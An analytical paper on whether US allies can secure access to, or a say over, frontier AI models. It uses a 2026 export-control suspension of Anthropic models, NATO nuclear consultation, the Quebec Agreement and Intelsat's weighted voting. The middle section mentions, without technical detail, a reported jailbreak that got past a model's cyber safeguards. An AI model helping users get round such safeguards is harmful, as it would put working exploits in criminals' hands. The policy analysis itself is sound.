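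No court ruled on whether the order was lawful in the one case that Mayer Brown describes. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A ban can therefore end before a judge rules on it, which leaves the government free to use the same legal theory again.

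### The American security case

Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours in one government test. Fable's safeguards were supposed to keep those abilities from the public. Then a company, reportedly Amazon, told officials it had got past them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". On his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that the models should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

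If those facts are right, a sudden stop was reasonable. Losing a model for three weeks is temporary, but a criminal who obtains a working attack keeps it even after the company repairs its safeguards. Consulting dozens of governments first could have drawn attention to the flaw while it was still open. Refusing to exempt allies also makes some sense, because a jailbreak works just as well from a British account. Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers thought the company had brought the shutdown on itself.

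Anthropic disputes the facts, saying the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It says the flaws Fable found were minor, already known, and ones that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the ban took a useful tool away from defenders. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". But outsiders have had only competing descriptions of the jailbreak, so it's hard to say who was right about how dangerous it was.

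The order also did not match the danger. Read literally, the letter would have let a hacker in Ohio keep using Fable while barring a hospital in Leeds from it. The likely explanation is that export controls, which apply to foreigners, were the quickest tool available. If so, the order treated allies differently from Americans more because of the statute than because anyone had judged allies a greater risk.

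Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the government's concern probably wasn't only about Anthropic.

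### Allies ask for an exception

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption for British people and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Another official told the New York Post, in a report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong", but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

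G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat said these partners could be countries or companies. The distinction matters a great deal to a government seeking access for its own agencies. The White House replied that it was in open communication with its allies and was still working on the security problem.

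On the last day the leaders also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who seemed to favour equitable access to AI products, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Companies that want foreign customers are natural allies for secondary states, and here the companies and the allied governments wanted much the same thing, but that wasn't enough to produce an agreement. President Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks, while The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the scheme as no more than "an idea floated over dinner". In the joint statement, the leaders asked officials to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

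Nine days after the summit, Lutnick created a category of "trusted partners", but its members were American. A second letter, on 26 June, let over 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. The British government could not claim access for its own engineers, although a British engineer working for one of those companies could use the model.

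### The controls end and the power remains

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that an ally could lose access even if it had done nothing wrong and Anthropic had kept every commitment.

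The restriction ended, but the power to impose it remained, as it did after the repeal of the Stamp Act. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A company that expects such a letter may withhold a model from foreign customers before anyone sends one.

The allies kept asking for access or consultation, but they didn't withhold their own cooperation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to be "included in the process" instead of having controls imposed on them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission hoped for talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. In the week before the controls ended, the European Union and several of its governments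 joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. That fits the suspicion that Washington can get what it wants from allies without promising them anything.

When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the United States was still deciding which allies could use the models best suited to cyber defence. At first, only a few allies, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos. Before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. But Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, expected the official programme to barely mention access. Leaving the matter to private conversations suited Washington, which could answer each ally separately, much better than it suited Estonia, because a small country has more influence when other allies join it in making the same request.

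### Britain's testers lose their early look

Unlike most allies, Britain could test advanced models before their release. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does this by voluntary arrangement with the companies. It had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to Mint, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had tested Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before their release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or it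 required only that American agencies test the models first.

As far as the public record shows, the two companies acted differently. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before release but declined to comment on the request, so it isn't clear whether it later withheld anything.

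Britain had even less legal recourse in September than in June. The June order rested on a legal document that a customer could challenge in court. In September there was only a request, and the institute's access already depended on goodwill. A company that had watched the events of June might also have doubted that it was free to refuse the request.

The United States has a serious reason to delay allies' access, because a model that can find holes in American networks may reveal them to whoever tests it. A short delay lets agencies repair the worst holes first, but if the delay has no end date, it soon becomes exclusion. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued in July that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing for American readiness in an AI-enabled global crisis and weakens the evidence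 base. British testers may also notice dangers that American ones have missed.

By 11 October the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Telegraph reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain had lobbied unsuccessfully in June for an exemption for all its people and companies. In October it asked on behalf of one institute, whose expertise is useful to the United States. Tolvia has no such institute and would have had much less to offer.

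### What can be inferred from one summer

At each stage, allies' access depended on the American government's discretion. This could harm allies even if Washington bore them no ill will. They lost the models because of a dispute between the American government and an American company, Anthropic, over a jailbreak that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly demonstrated.

The quick return of access in June is weak evidence of the allies' influence, because American customers had lost the models too, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the ban would have harmed Americans far less, and Washington could have kept it in place much longer. Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations, is closer to that situation. Developers now have a reason to build nationality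 checks, so that another order doesn't force them to shut down everywhere, but those checks would also make it easier to cut off foreigners alone.

The Next Web reported that British hospitals, banks and government researchers suddenly lost tools built on Fable. But Fable was new, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. Those weeks are therefore a poor guide to how a country's public services might collapse, and the American reply that nobody is entitled to a new product is strongest here.

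The episode also cannot show how a treaty would have fared. No treaty existed, and what Washington did without an obligation is weak evidence of what it would have done under one. An access guarantee would almost certainly have contained an exception for security emergencies, and the United States might have used it on 12 June with the same immediate result. The guarantee could have mattered in the following days, by obliging Washington to give reasons, hear the allies and end the suspension by a set date. But Washington might have ignored those duties, as a realist would expect when a government believes its own networks are at risk.

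## Consultation before decisions: what alliances promised and delivered

A right to be consulted constrains a leading state less than a veto or an access guarantee, because the leading state still makes the decision. Washington is therefore more likely to grant it. At least one partner, the United Arab Emirates, asked for something like it in the summer of 2026. The right's value depends heavily on its wording.

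Suppose the United States promises to consult Tolvia before anyone withdraws the AI model that Tolvia's hospitals use. The promise needs a trigger, and someone has to judge whether it has been met. Under Article 4 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members consult whenever any one of them believes a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. A similar rule would let Tolvia call a meeting itself. If the United States promised only to consult on "important" decisions, Washington could decide which ones qualified.

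Tolvia also needs enough notice to act. Its hospitals can print patient records with a day's warning and test another model with two months' warning. It needs to know why the Americans want to withdraw the model, or it can only plead. Someone with authority has to reply on Tolvia's behalf, since an ambassador who must ask for instructions may reply too late. Finally, the Americans need some duty to consider the reply. They might only have to listen, or they might have to wait, respond in writing and explain why they rejected a milder measure.

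As early as 1951, NATO's members distinguished between informing one another and consulting one another, according to the alliance's once-secret study of its own record (NATO, 1963). That year, a committee of ministers from five of the smaller and middle-sized members said that consultation had to happen early. At best it would lead members to act together, and at the least it would stop one member's policy from damaging the common interest.

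### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain once had a much stronger right over the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the weapon. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme and divide scarce materials. Because the United States was paying most of the production costs, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

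The Americans sought Britain's consent before they used the atomic bomb on Japan. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes only minor discussion between Churchill and one of his ministers. Wilson gave Britain's agreement on 4 July (U.S. State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1945). Britain had about nine weeks to use its veto but didn't object, so it is unclear whether an objection would have stopped the Americans.

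The partnership broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Gordon Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department summary, describes the quarrel over what that phrase meant. Britain planned to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help with the designs. American officials were uneasy about helping to build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that the United States cooperated on raw materials, which benefited it, but much less on work that would benefit Britain. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science.

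Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred American officials from sharing most atomic information with foreign governments. Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement in secret, without asking Congress, so it had few defenders there. When senior senators learned that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon, they pressed the administration to remove the clause.

Britain and the United States had divided new uranium ore equally since July 1946, and Britain was accumulating far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. This helped bring Washington back to negotiations in late 1947. Under the *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, of January 1948, Britain gave up its veto on the use of atomic weapons and the United States got most of the new ore. In return, the governments would exchange information in nine areas, but only as far as their laws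 allowed, so the 1946 Act still limited what the United States could share. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than Britain wanted. According to a U.S. State Department briefing, the arrangement didn't need the Senate's approval because it took the form of a committee minute.

During the Korean War, Attlee went to Washington after reports that Truman was considering using the atomic bomb. On 7 December 1950, Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman replied that if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. The next day, Truman's advisers replaced the promise with a communiqué that expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. Documents collected with the *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) show that American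 officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own.

Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had shown it could build nuclear weapons without American help. It had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made Washington keener to pool scientific work. Congress changed the law to allow exchanges of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and at that point only Britain qualified. Tolvia can't regain a say in decisions this way because it can't build a frontier model.

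The way the Quebec Agreement ended may matter more for AI. A president can sincerely promise to consult allies, and Congress can then outlaw sharing the information. A public promise with congressional approval would be harder to get, but Congress would have to debate sharing the information before the promise was made.

### NATO's promises and exceptions

Consultation in NATO's early years was often limited. In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the other foreign ministers that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to discuss. Smaller members wanted the large ones to consult them before settling matters among themselves, but several were unwilling to give their own opinions. Paul-Henri Spaak, a later secretary general, called this unwillingness *le refus d'opinion*.

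In May 1956 NATO's council asked the foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway to recommend improvements. Before this Committee of Three reported, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt without first consulting the council or the United States. The committee recommended that members tell the council of any development that significantly affected the alliance, as a step towards real consultation and not "merely as a formality". A NATO study written seven years later found that governments had not done this consistently. By then nobody was proposing new principles, and the secretaries general kept saying that what was missing was "the will of governments to consult".

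Nuclear weapons made the problem more urgent. When Dulles said in 1954 that the United States would retaliate instantly at places of "our own choosing", Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wondered whether "our" included the allies. He suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, follows the argument into the 1980s.

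At Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers adopted guidelines on consulting before using nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be very little opportunity to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, members expected to consult. If it made a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces couldn't hold, members would consult in the council before any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the guidelines applied only "time and circumstances permitting". A 1985 US Senate report concluded that this made consultation optional, and that commanders did not need it to release the weapons.

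It made sense to match the amount of consultation to the urgency of the attack. The exception for when time and circumstances did not permit consultation was much less satisfactory, because it set no test for when this was the case, and in practice the United States would judge that for itself.

The allies also worried that the United States might take its weapons away. *Nuclear Arms* (1962), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said they wanted guarantees against a unilateral American reduction and some control over the weapons' use. After Athens, the British defence minister told Parliament that non-nuclear members now had greater assurance that the weapons they relied on would be available (Hansard, 1962). Tolvia likewise worries about what the leading state will do with its most powerful AI systems and whether it will withdraw them.

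### A seat in planning

Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, European governments doubted that Washington would risk those cities to defend them. One proposed solution was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. Its supporters never worked out what would happen if the other countries wanted to fire and the United States refused. NATO had abandoned the plan by the mid-1960s.

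The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had by then proposed a committee to increase the allies' part in nuclear policy. His proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created in December 1966. Seven countries attended its first meeting in April 1967, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017). In a memorandum, the American secretary of state, William Rogers, described four permanent members (the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy) and three places that rotated among the others.

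The group planned policy in peacetime and had no substantive part in wartime decisions. Planning was still useful to allies, because a country that helps write a plan can influence a decision years before anyone has to make it. European members worked on guidelines for the first use of short-range nuclear weapons, and NATO adopted a provisional version in 1969.

In 1968 NATO's members also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected by a proposed nuclear strike. These were the countries whose territory the weapons would hit or be launched from, and those supplying the warheads or delivery systems. They had no formal veto. When NATO's staff sent members a questionnaire that year about detailed consultation procedures, every ally replied except the United States. The American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, explained that such procedures might paralyse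 the decision and encourage the Soviet Union to test the alliance. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American representative to NATO, said in 1974 that consultation did not aim to produce a collective view.

### Whether allies changed American decisions

Consultation may still have been useful. *Cooperation among Democracies* (Risse-Kappen, 1995) argues that Canada and the West European allies influenced American policy more than most analysts assume. Allies could appeal to the shared expectation that members consult each other, use domestic pressures as leverage in negotiations, and form coalitions with sympathetic officials and groups in other countries. *Cooperation within NATO* (Bures, 1997), a dissertation on British and French influence, also found that cohesion among the weaker allies helped, but that coalitions across borders mattered more.

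The influence allies gain through consultation is hard to measure. Attlee went to Washington in 1950 to discourage Truman from using the bomb, and Truman didn't use it. But the American position paper written before the talks already stressed a desire not to use it, and recommended no commitment that would restrict the United States. Attlee may have strengthened a view that Truman already held. Observers could easily overestimate allies' influence from outcomes like this one. They could also underestimate it in cases where American officials dropped an idea early because they knew how London would react.

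Allies also made some major decisions without consulting each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States mostly informed its NATO allies of a blockade it had already chosen, and it faced little penalty for doing so. When Britain and France kept their Suez plans secret, the United States responded by refusing to support the pound, and Britain had to stop the operation. All three countries were expected to consult their allies, but only the United States, as the strongest, could punish those that didn't.

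Skybolt, an American missile, is a closer parallel to losing an AI model. Britain had chosen it to arm its bombers after cancelling a missile of its own. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results. Britain had some warning, but it had no part in the decision and no replacement ready. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then met Kennedy at Nassau. The talks did not save Skybolt, but Macmillan persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain a better missile, the submarine-launched Polaris. He could bargain because Kennedy valued Britain and didn't want the cancellation to bring down Macmillan's government.

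These cases suggest that consultation works best before officials have committed themselves, and for allies that have friends inside the American government or have something it needs. They also suggest that a consultation right should come with regular contact at lower levels. Through such contact, Tolvia's technical staff might learn in March that an American agency is worried about a model, three months before its ambassador would learn that the agency has acted.

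### When to consult about AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes that companies tell their own government before a frontier training run. Later they might also have to submit a risk assessment, and regulators could decide on release after independent tests. An alliance could also have that government share part of the information with its partners and hear their views.

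The number of notices should be manageable. Belfield noted in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out such runs, and each did so once or twice a year. He uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, which he expects regulators to raise over time. A threshold fixed in a treaty would soon cover too many models, so members would need to revise it regularly.

The table sets out one possible procedure. The periods are illustrative.

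| Decision | Notice | What partners receive | What the leading state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a very large training run | 60 days | Planned compute, security measures, expected abilities and test plan | Answer written concerns before the run starts |
| Put a model to work on AI research | 30 days | The tasks it will do, who checks its work and how staff can stop it | Hold a hearing and record any changes |
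| Release a model | 21 days | Test results, safeguards and any countries left out | Give reasons for leaving out a partner |
| Withdraw access | 30 days, or notice at once in an emergency | The reason, the services affected, milder options and an end date | Hear partners and justify each extension |

Partners would probably have most trouble enforcing the second row. A company can put a model to work on its own research without releasing anything, so outsiders may see no sign of it. Yet this could be when a leading state's advantage starts to grow quickly and it no longer benefits from keeping its earlier promises. The trigger is also hard to define, because engineers already use AI to write code. It might be the point at which AI systems plan and run an agreed share of a company's experiments without a person directing each one. A company that measured this share itself would be tempted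 to underreport it.

The rule for withdrawal has to apply whether the company or the US government makes the decision. Otherwise the government could avoid consulting anyone by privately asking the company to act, much as it asked developers to withhold models from Britain's testers.

Each partner would name an official who could speak for it and a deputy for nights and holidays. NATO's idea of special weight would also be useful. If Tolvia's hospitals rely on a model that another member's government uses only to draft speeches, Tolvia should be heard first and at greater length.

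### The June 2026 order, with a procedure

On 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. If it had already accepted these rules, the emergency version of the fourth row would have applied.

- **Before 12 June:** The administration asks Anthropic to pause the release. It also sends a one-page warning to a few cleared officials in partner governments, saying that a suspension is possible but giving no technical details.
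- **12 June, day 0:** The commerce secretary suspends access. Partners get a suspension notice when the company does, with a signed statement of why the department could not give 30 days' notice.
- **13 June, day 1:** American specialists show the jailbreak to cleared testers, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute.
- **14 June, day 2:** Partners send impact statements. Tolvia lists the hospital systems that have stopped working and those that can run on an older model.
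- **16 June, day 4:** The Commerce and State departments hold a hearing. The testers submit a written opinion, and partners propose a milder measure, such as blocking requests to search software for flaws while letting other uses resume.
- **19 June, day 7:** Washington sends a written decision that answers each proposal.
- **26 June, day 14:** The suspension ends unless the commerce secretary signs an extension supported by current evidence.

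The first day would have gone much as it did, because Washington would never have agreed to a consultation right that prevented an immediate stop.

The procedure might have made a difference in the following week. The testers' opinion would have helped governments judge the competing accounts of the jailbreak, and the State Department would have had to hear the allies' objections. If the testers had agreed with Anthropic that the flaws were minor, Washington would have found it awkward to reject the milder measure on day 7.

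The controls actually ended on 30 June. With the procedure, allies might at best have regained some access about 11 days earlier, on 19 June. If Washington had used the extension, they might have regained it no sooner. Those 11 days would matter to a hospital with no older model to fall back on, but they are a modest benefit from a new diplomatic procedure. The procedure would have helped more if the controls had lasted for months.

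### Speed and leaks

American governments have usually objected that consultation takes too long. President Eisenhower accepted that he couldn't disregard British views in a war that broke out "in, so to speak, normal fashion", but thought a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor would require immediate action. That exception is reasonable, but it covers few decisions about AI, because training runs last months and companies plan releases well in advance. If partners read the test results while the company finishes its own checks, 21 days' notice needn't delay the release by 21 days.

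Without a deadline, a partner could hold up a release by not answering, and companies could fairly complain that a rival might release its model first. A deadline solves most of this problem, because the leading state could go ahead once it had passed. The procedure would still have to work if a message were missed. NATO's commanders planned to send a warning before formally requesting to use nuclear weapons, so that ministers could start thinking before they had the full case. The warning before 12 June in the example serves the same purpose.

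Leaks are a more serious problem. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain sent to work on the wartime atomic bomb project, passed secrets from the project to the Soviet Union. If leaked, a notice about a jailbreak could help criminals, and one about a training run could help a competitor in a partner country. Sending either notice to 30 governments would increase the number of people who might leak it.

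The Quebec Agreement reserved the fullest exchange of information for members of its committee and their immediate technical advisers. An AI procedure could similarly tell every partner what was about to happen and when, but show the technical evidence only to a few cleared testers. A government that leaked would lose the technical briefings but still receive the basic notices. This would reduce the risk, but Tolvia, which has no testers of its own, would have to trust Britain's account of what the testers saw.

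Some secrets are too dangerous to share even with a few allies. But an exception to consultation for such secrets needs a named official's signature and an end date, because governments may otherwise use it to hide embarrassing decisions.

### How consultation becomes ritual

A leading state can fully follow a consultation procedure without letting it affect the decision. In 1969 American officials considered an arrangement under which they would not have to consult NATO about a commander's formal request for nuclear weapons until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it. Allies would have been commenting on a decision that was nearly made.

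NATO's exercises had a similar weakness. After one in 1975, the West German ambassador complained that his government had sent senior people and others had not. In some exercises, military staff played the political leaders. *No Annihilation Without Representation* reports that a participant in a 1968 exercise noticed officers being trained to write requests that made the battle look desperate enough to win approval. An AI company could similarly learn to write its notices with whatever level of alarm had worked the last time.

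Weaker states can also prefer consultation that is only a formality. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government feared that if voters knew Denmark could influence nuclear decisions, they would press the government to prevent the use of the weapons. West Germany wanted to be heard, but it also wanted a quick American decision, because delay could mean more destruction on its own territory. A health minister in Tolvia might similarly prefer not to comment on a model's release, since anyone consulted would share the blame if the model later harmed patients.

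Partners could make it harder for the leading state to substitute notice for consultation by rehearsing the procedure every year with the ministers who would take part, and by publishing a summary of each case once it was safe to do so. NATO's defence ministers published a communiqué after every meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group until 2007 (Walberque, *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*). An AI summary should say what the leading state proposed, what partners asked for and what the leading state changed. If a dozen cases passed without a change to any date, safeguard or list of excluded countries, partners would probably be receiving notice rather than being consulted, although the decisions might all have been sound. Partners who were only receiving notice would have good reason to ask for a vote.

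## Votes, vetoes and shared keys in a joint project

The worth of a vote depends on how many votes a decision needs, who holds the rest, and whether losing members will accept the result. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, used weighted voting for decades. William MacAskill based his plan for a joint AGI project largely on Intelsat.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

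Intelsat's members paid for the satellites, and their ownership and votes were proportional to what they had paid. Negotiators set the shares by estimating each country's future use of the system from its international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

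The study puts the United States' original share of the votes at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The annex to the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%, which fits the minimum better. Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 83% of its original share. That is 50.6% if it started with 61.0%, but 49.9%, short of a majority, if it started with 60.1%.

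A committee governed the system. Any member with at least 1.5% of the votes had a seat, and smaller members could combine their votes to get one. The committee tried to agree unanimously and, according to Forethought, usually did. When it couldn't, it settled ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide those alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger vote, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, charges to users, large contracts, launches and the terms for new members. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held. The United States had 61 points, so the threshold was 73.5. It therefore needed support from some of the other members, who had 39 points between them and could not pass any of these decisions without it.

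If the committee hadn't agreed after 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for some of these decisions. The lower margin applied to the choice of satellite for the first global network, and to budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases. The table shows which partners could give the United States enough votes under the original shares.

| Partners voting with the United States | Their points | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
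|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No, 0.1 short |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes, exactly |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No, 0.3 short | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

The European members had 30.5 points. If they stayed united, they could block a major decision for 60 days, because the only other partners, Canada, Australia and Japan, had just 8.5 between them. After that the required margin fell to 8.5, so the United States could go ahead with those three. This was useful to Washington, which had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. But it also gave each of the three some power, since a united Europe needed only one of them to keep blocking.

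A less obvious rule protected the partners in ordinary decisions. The committee couldn't meet unless the members present, not counting the largest, had at least 8.5 points between them. If the Europeans and Japan had stayed away, Canada and Australia would have had only 6.5 between them, and the United States couldn't have used its majority. A boycott is a crude protection, though, because it also stops business that the absent members want done.

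Europe's position would have weakened as Intelsat grew. Once new members held their full 17 points, the United States could have passed a major decision with their support and without any other founder. A fixed margin guarantees that the leading state needs votes from other members, but that state may be able to choose which members it relies on.

### The company that ran the satellites

The committee also relied on an American company to carry out its decisions. The US government had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat cast the American votes on the committee. As manager, it also proposed the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the network. It had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed the treaty.

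The partners could refuse to approve a contract worth more than $500,000. They couldn't easily give the work to someone else, because the treaty named Comsat as manager and only the American government had rockets to launch the satellites. Intelsat itself also couldn't own property or sue. The United States Delegation's *Legal Status of INTELSAT Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) explains that it was a joint venture with no legal existence apart from its members.

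So the partners had a real say over what Comsat would build, but much less power to make it obey. They seldom needed that power, because the satellites carried telephone calls and no owner could use them to overpower the others. An AI contractor, or its government, would probably have more reason to disobey.

### The American vote after 1973

The United States got such favourable terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them. Both sides expected Europe to catch up technically and bargain from a better position later. Washington accepted this because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and it got the high-orbit system it wanted.

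The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and made Intelsat a legal body that owned its satellites. Comsat's management ended in 1979 after a transition. A board of about 20 governors replaced the committee. Votes still followed use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and the other governors divided any excess equally. The treaty is reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

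Suppose the United States accounted for 50% of the use and the board had 20 governors. The other 19 would split the 10 surplus points equally, gaining about 0.53 each. A governor with 1 point would rise to 1.53, and one with 10 would rise to 10.53, so the smallest users gained the most in proportion.

The board could approve an important proposal in either of two ways. The first required at least four governors with two thirds of the vote between them, so the United States had to find another 26.7 percentage points of the vote from at least three others. The second required all but three of the governors, whatever their combined share of the vote. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore override the United States and two allies, so the United States needed three other governors to block a proposal.

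This was a large change from 1964, when the United States could block any decision alone, but it came after Washington had made the choices it cared about most. The same arrangement may serve partners poorly in AI if the first very capable system gives its owner a lasting advantage, because the partners would get fairer votes when there was less left to decide.

Intelsat's later history shows another limit on voting power. In the 1990s the United States wanted to privatise the organisation, and Congress didn't have to rely on American votes inside it. Under the ORBIT Act, the United States would oppose Intelsat's applications for new orbital positions for additional services until it privatised as Congress required. Other rich countries had also lost interest in the organisation by then. Competition had forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and its rule against charging different prices in different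 places spread those cuts to developing countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more.

In 2001 the members turned the satellite business into a private company. The treaty organisation continued as ITSO to oversee that company on behalf of its members, of which ITSO (2018) counts 149. When it wanted to protect orbital positions that the members regarded as their common heritage, ITSO (2006) had to petition the American communications regulator to change the company's licences. Members have since lost some of those positions, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026). Governments that give up a shared asset and keep only a right of oversight may have to ask another country's regulator for help.

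### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill accepts that the group leaves out most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a meaningful say.

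The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have verifiably not trained frontier models without the project's permission and haven't attacked its members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries would have votes in proportion to their ownership, but companies and individuals would have none.

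Tolvia would get very little from the reserved 10%. If 180 countries qualified and Tolvia had a thousandth of their combined population, its share would be about 0.03%. A board seat requires contributing more than 1% of the investment, which would cost Tolvia over $10 billion if the project raised $1 trillion. Intelsat let small members combine to claim a seat, but MacAskill's outline doesn't include this option. Even a founder such as New Zealand might not qualify, because MacAskill doesn't specify how the eight founders would divide the 15%, and New Zealand's part could be less than 1%.

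### Counting the votes

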